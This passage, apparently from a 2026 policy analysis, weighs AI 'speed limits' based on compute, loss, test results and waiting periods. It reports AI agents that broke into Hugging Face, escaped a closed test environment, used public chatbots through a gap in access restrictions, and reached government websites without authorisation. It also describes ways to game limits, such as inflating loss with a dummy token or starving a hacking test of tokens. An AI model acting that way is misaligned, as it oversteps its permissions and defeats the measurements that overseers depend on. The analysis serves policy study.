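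Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on the company's behalf. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

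In their essay, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its immediate effect, since it would not have stopped any training run on the day it appeared. But publishing OpenAI's loss curve gave competitors useful information, and other people can now propose a numerical limit and ask the company to accept it.

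With a loss limit, developers using a familiar method could tell in advance whether a planned run would cross the limit, because they can forecast loss well. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because more efficient use of compute is a large part of recent progress.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomes the release of OpenAI's data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but has three objections to using it as a limit.

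The first is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. Under Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements", developers could limit the finished model's test results as well as its loss. But test results can only stop people from using a model that already exists, whereas a forecast of loss can stop a run before it starts.

The second objection is that a developer can easily make a model's loss look worse than it is. For example, a company could add a meaningless token to its model's vocabulary, give it a probability of 5 per cent at every position, and reduce all the other probabilities in proportion. Each real token would then have 0.95 times its former probability, which raises the loss by −ln(0.95), or about 0.051 nats. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of 0.73, the same as OpenAI's best model in November.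 Removing the extra token would restore the original model, with all its abilities.

An inspector with access to the model would notice such a crude trick. The inspector could also compare the reported loss with a forecast from the developer's smaller runs. A loss 7 per cent above the forecast would stand out, because such forecasts are usually far more accurate. Subtler methods, such as choosing training text that differs slightly from the test text, would be harder to catch. Davidmanheim accepts that sabotage on a known test text is trivial but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate. For instance, a company that wants a low score on a hacking test can give its model too few tokens to finish.

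Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's worry that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. A model may score well in ways its developer did not want, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. If developers shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, their models could be less capable in some respects but harder to control.

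The strength of this objection depends on how much further developers could shift toward reinforcement learning. They already invest heavily in it because it is worthwhile, so a limit on loss may change their plans less than Kaplan fears. If it changes them a lot, a second limit would be needed on the amount of reinforcement learning or on test results. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica notes, that companies could use the time to find better ways of training. A cap on compute and a simple delay have the same weakness.

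Stein-Perlman raises another difficulty: nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to end a pause, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will find out soon. The difficulty applies to any limit with a milestone. A milestone such as a new kind of monitor is easier to recognise than safety, but if developers can declare that their own monitor is good enough, they will do so whenever waiting becomes expensive.

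### Pauses and delays in 2026

These proposals have not been put into practice, but both companies say they have already held back. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed an AI agent's escape from a closed test environment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, describes a series of incidents before the pause. In one, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in the company's restrictions on internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

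Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model and says that no accident prompted the delay. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that the delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Anthropic has also adopted a "speed limit", under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents these steps as a voluntary start on rules that should become law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. He still opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He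 argues that the risk depends on the choices developers make, and that moving more slowly gives them time to choose well.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse but considers Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Mowshowitz also argues that a company that races to the front to set an example draws its rivals into the race. A short delay by such a company does not settle that argument, because the company can lose little by delaying if it keeps its lead.

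If methods improve sixfold a year, they improve by about 23 per cent during a six-week delay. If Anthropic adopts those improvements, a run with the planned number of operations will produce a better model in January than it would have in November. The delay is useful if safety research gains more in those weeks than capability research does, which depends more on what the company's staff do in that time than on the date.

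The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei reportedly wants in law (Reuters, cited by Parekh). Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models in August, September and November, or one about every six weeks. At that pace, a two-week wait covers about a third of the time between models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than the interval, so researchers would have to build each model with help from one at least two generations older. This would slow the feedback from one model to the next without requiring anyone to predict what a model can do.

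### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it measures | Known before training? | How it ages | How developers could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Operations used in training | Yes, from the plan for the run | More capable models slip under a fixed line | Shift compute to work that the count omits |
| Compute cap | The same | Yes | Permitted models improve unless the cap falls | Hide chips, or use more efficient methods |
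| Limit on loss | Error in predicting text | Yes, as a forecast for a familiar method | Counts better pretraining automatically, but later training gets more from the same loss | Make loss look worse, or rely on later training |
| Limit on test results | Performance of the finished model | No | Models outgrow the tests | Test with small budgets, or train the model to do badly |
| Waiting period | Time before a new model helps build the next | Yes, because the rule fixes it | Allows more progress per day as research speeds up | Present a new model as an update to an old one |

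Every instrument in the table needs revision, so how quickly it can be revised may matter more than its initial threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year and a legislature takes two years to respond, that compute falls by a factor of 36 in the meantime, which is more than the tenfold difference between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26.
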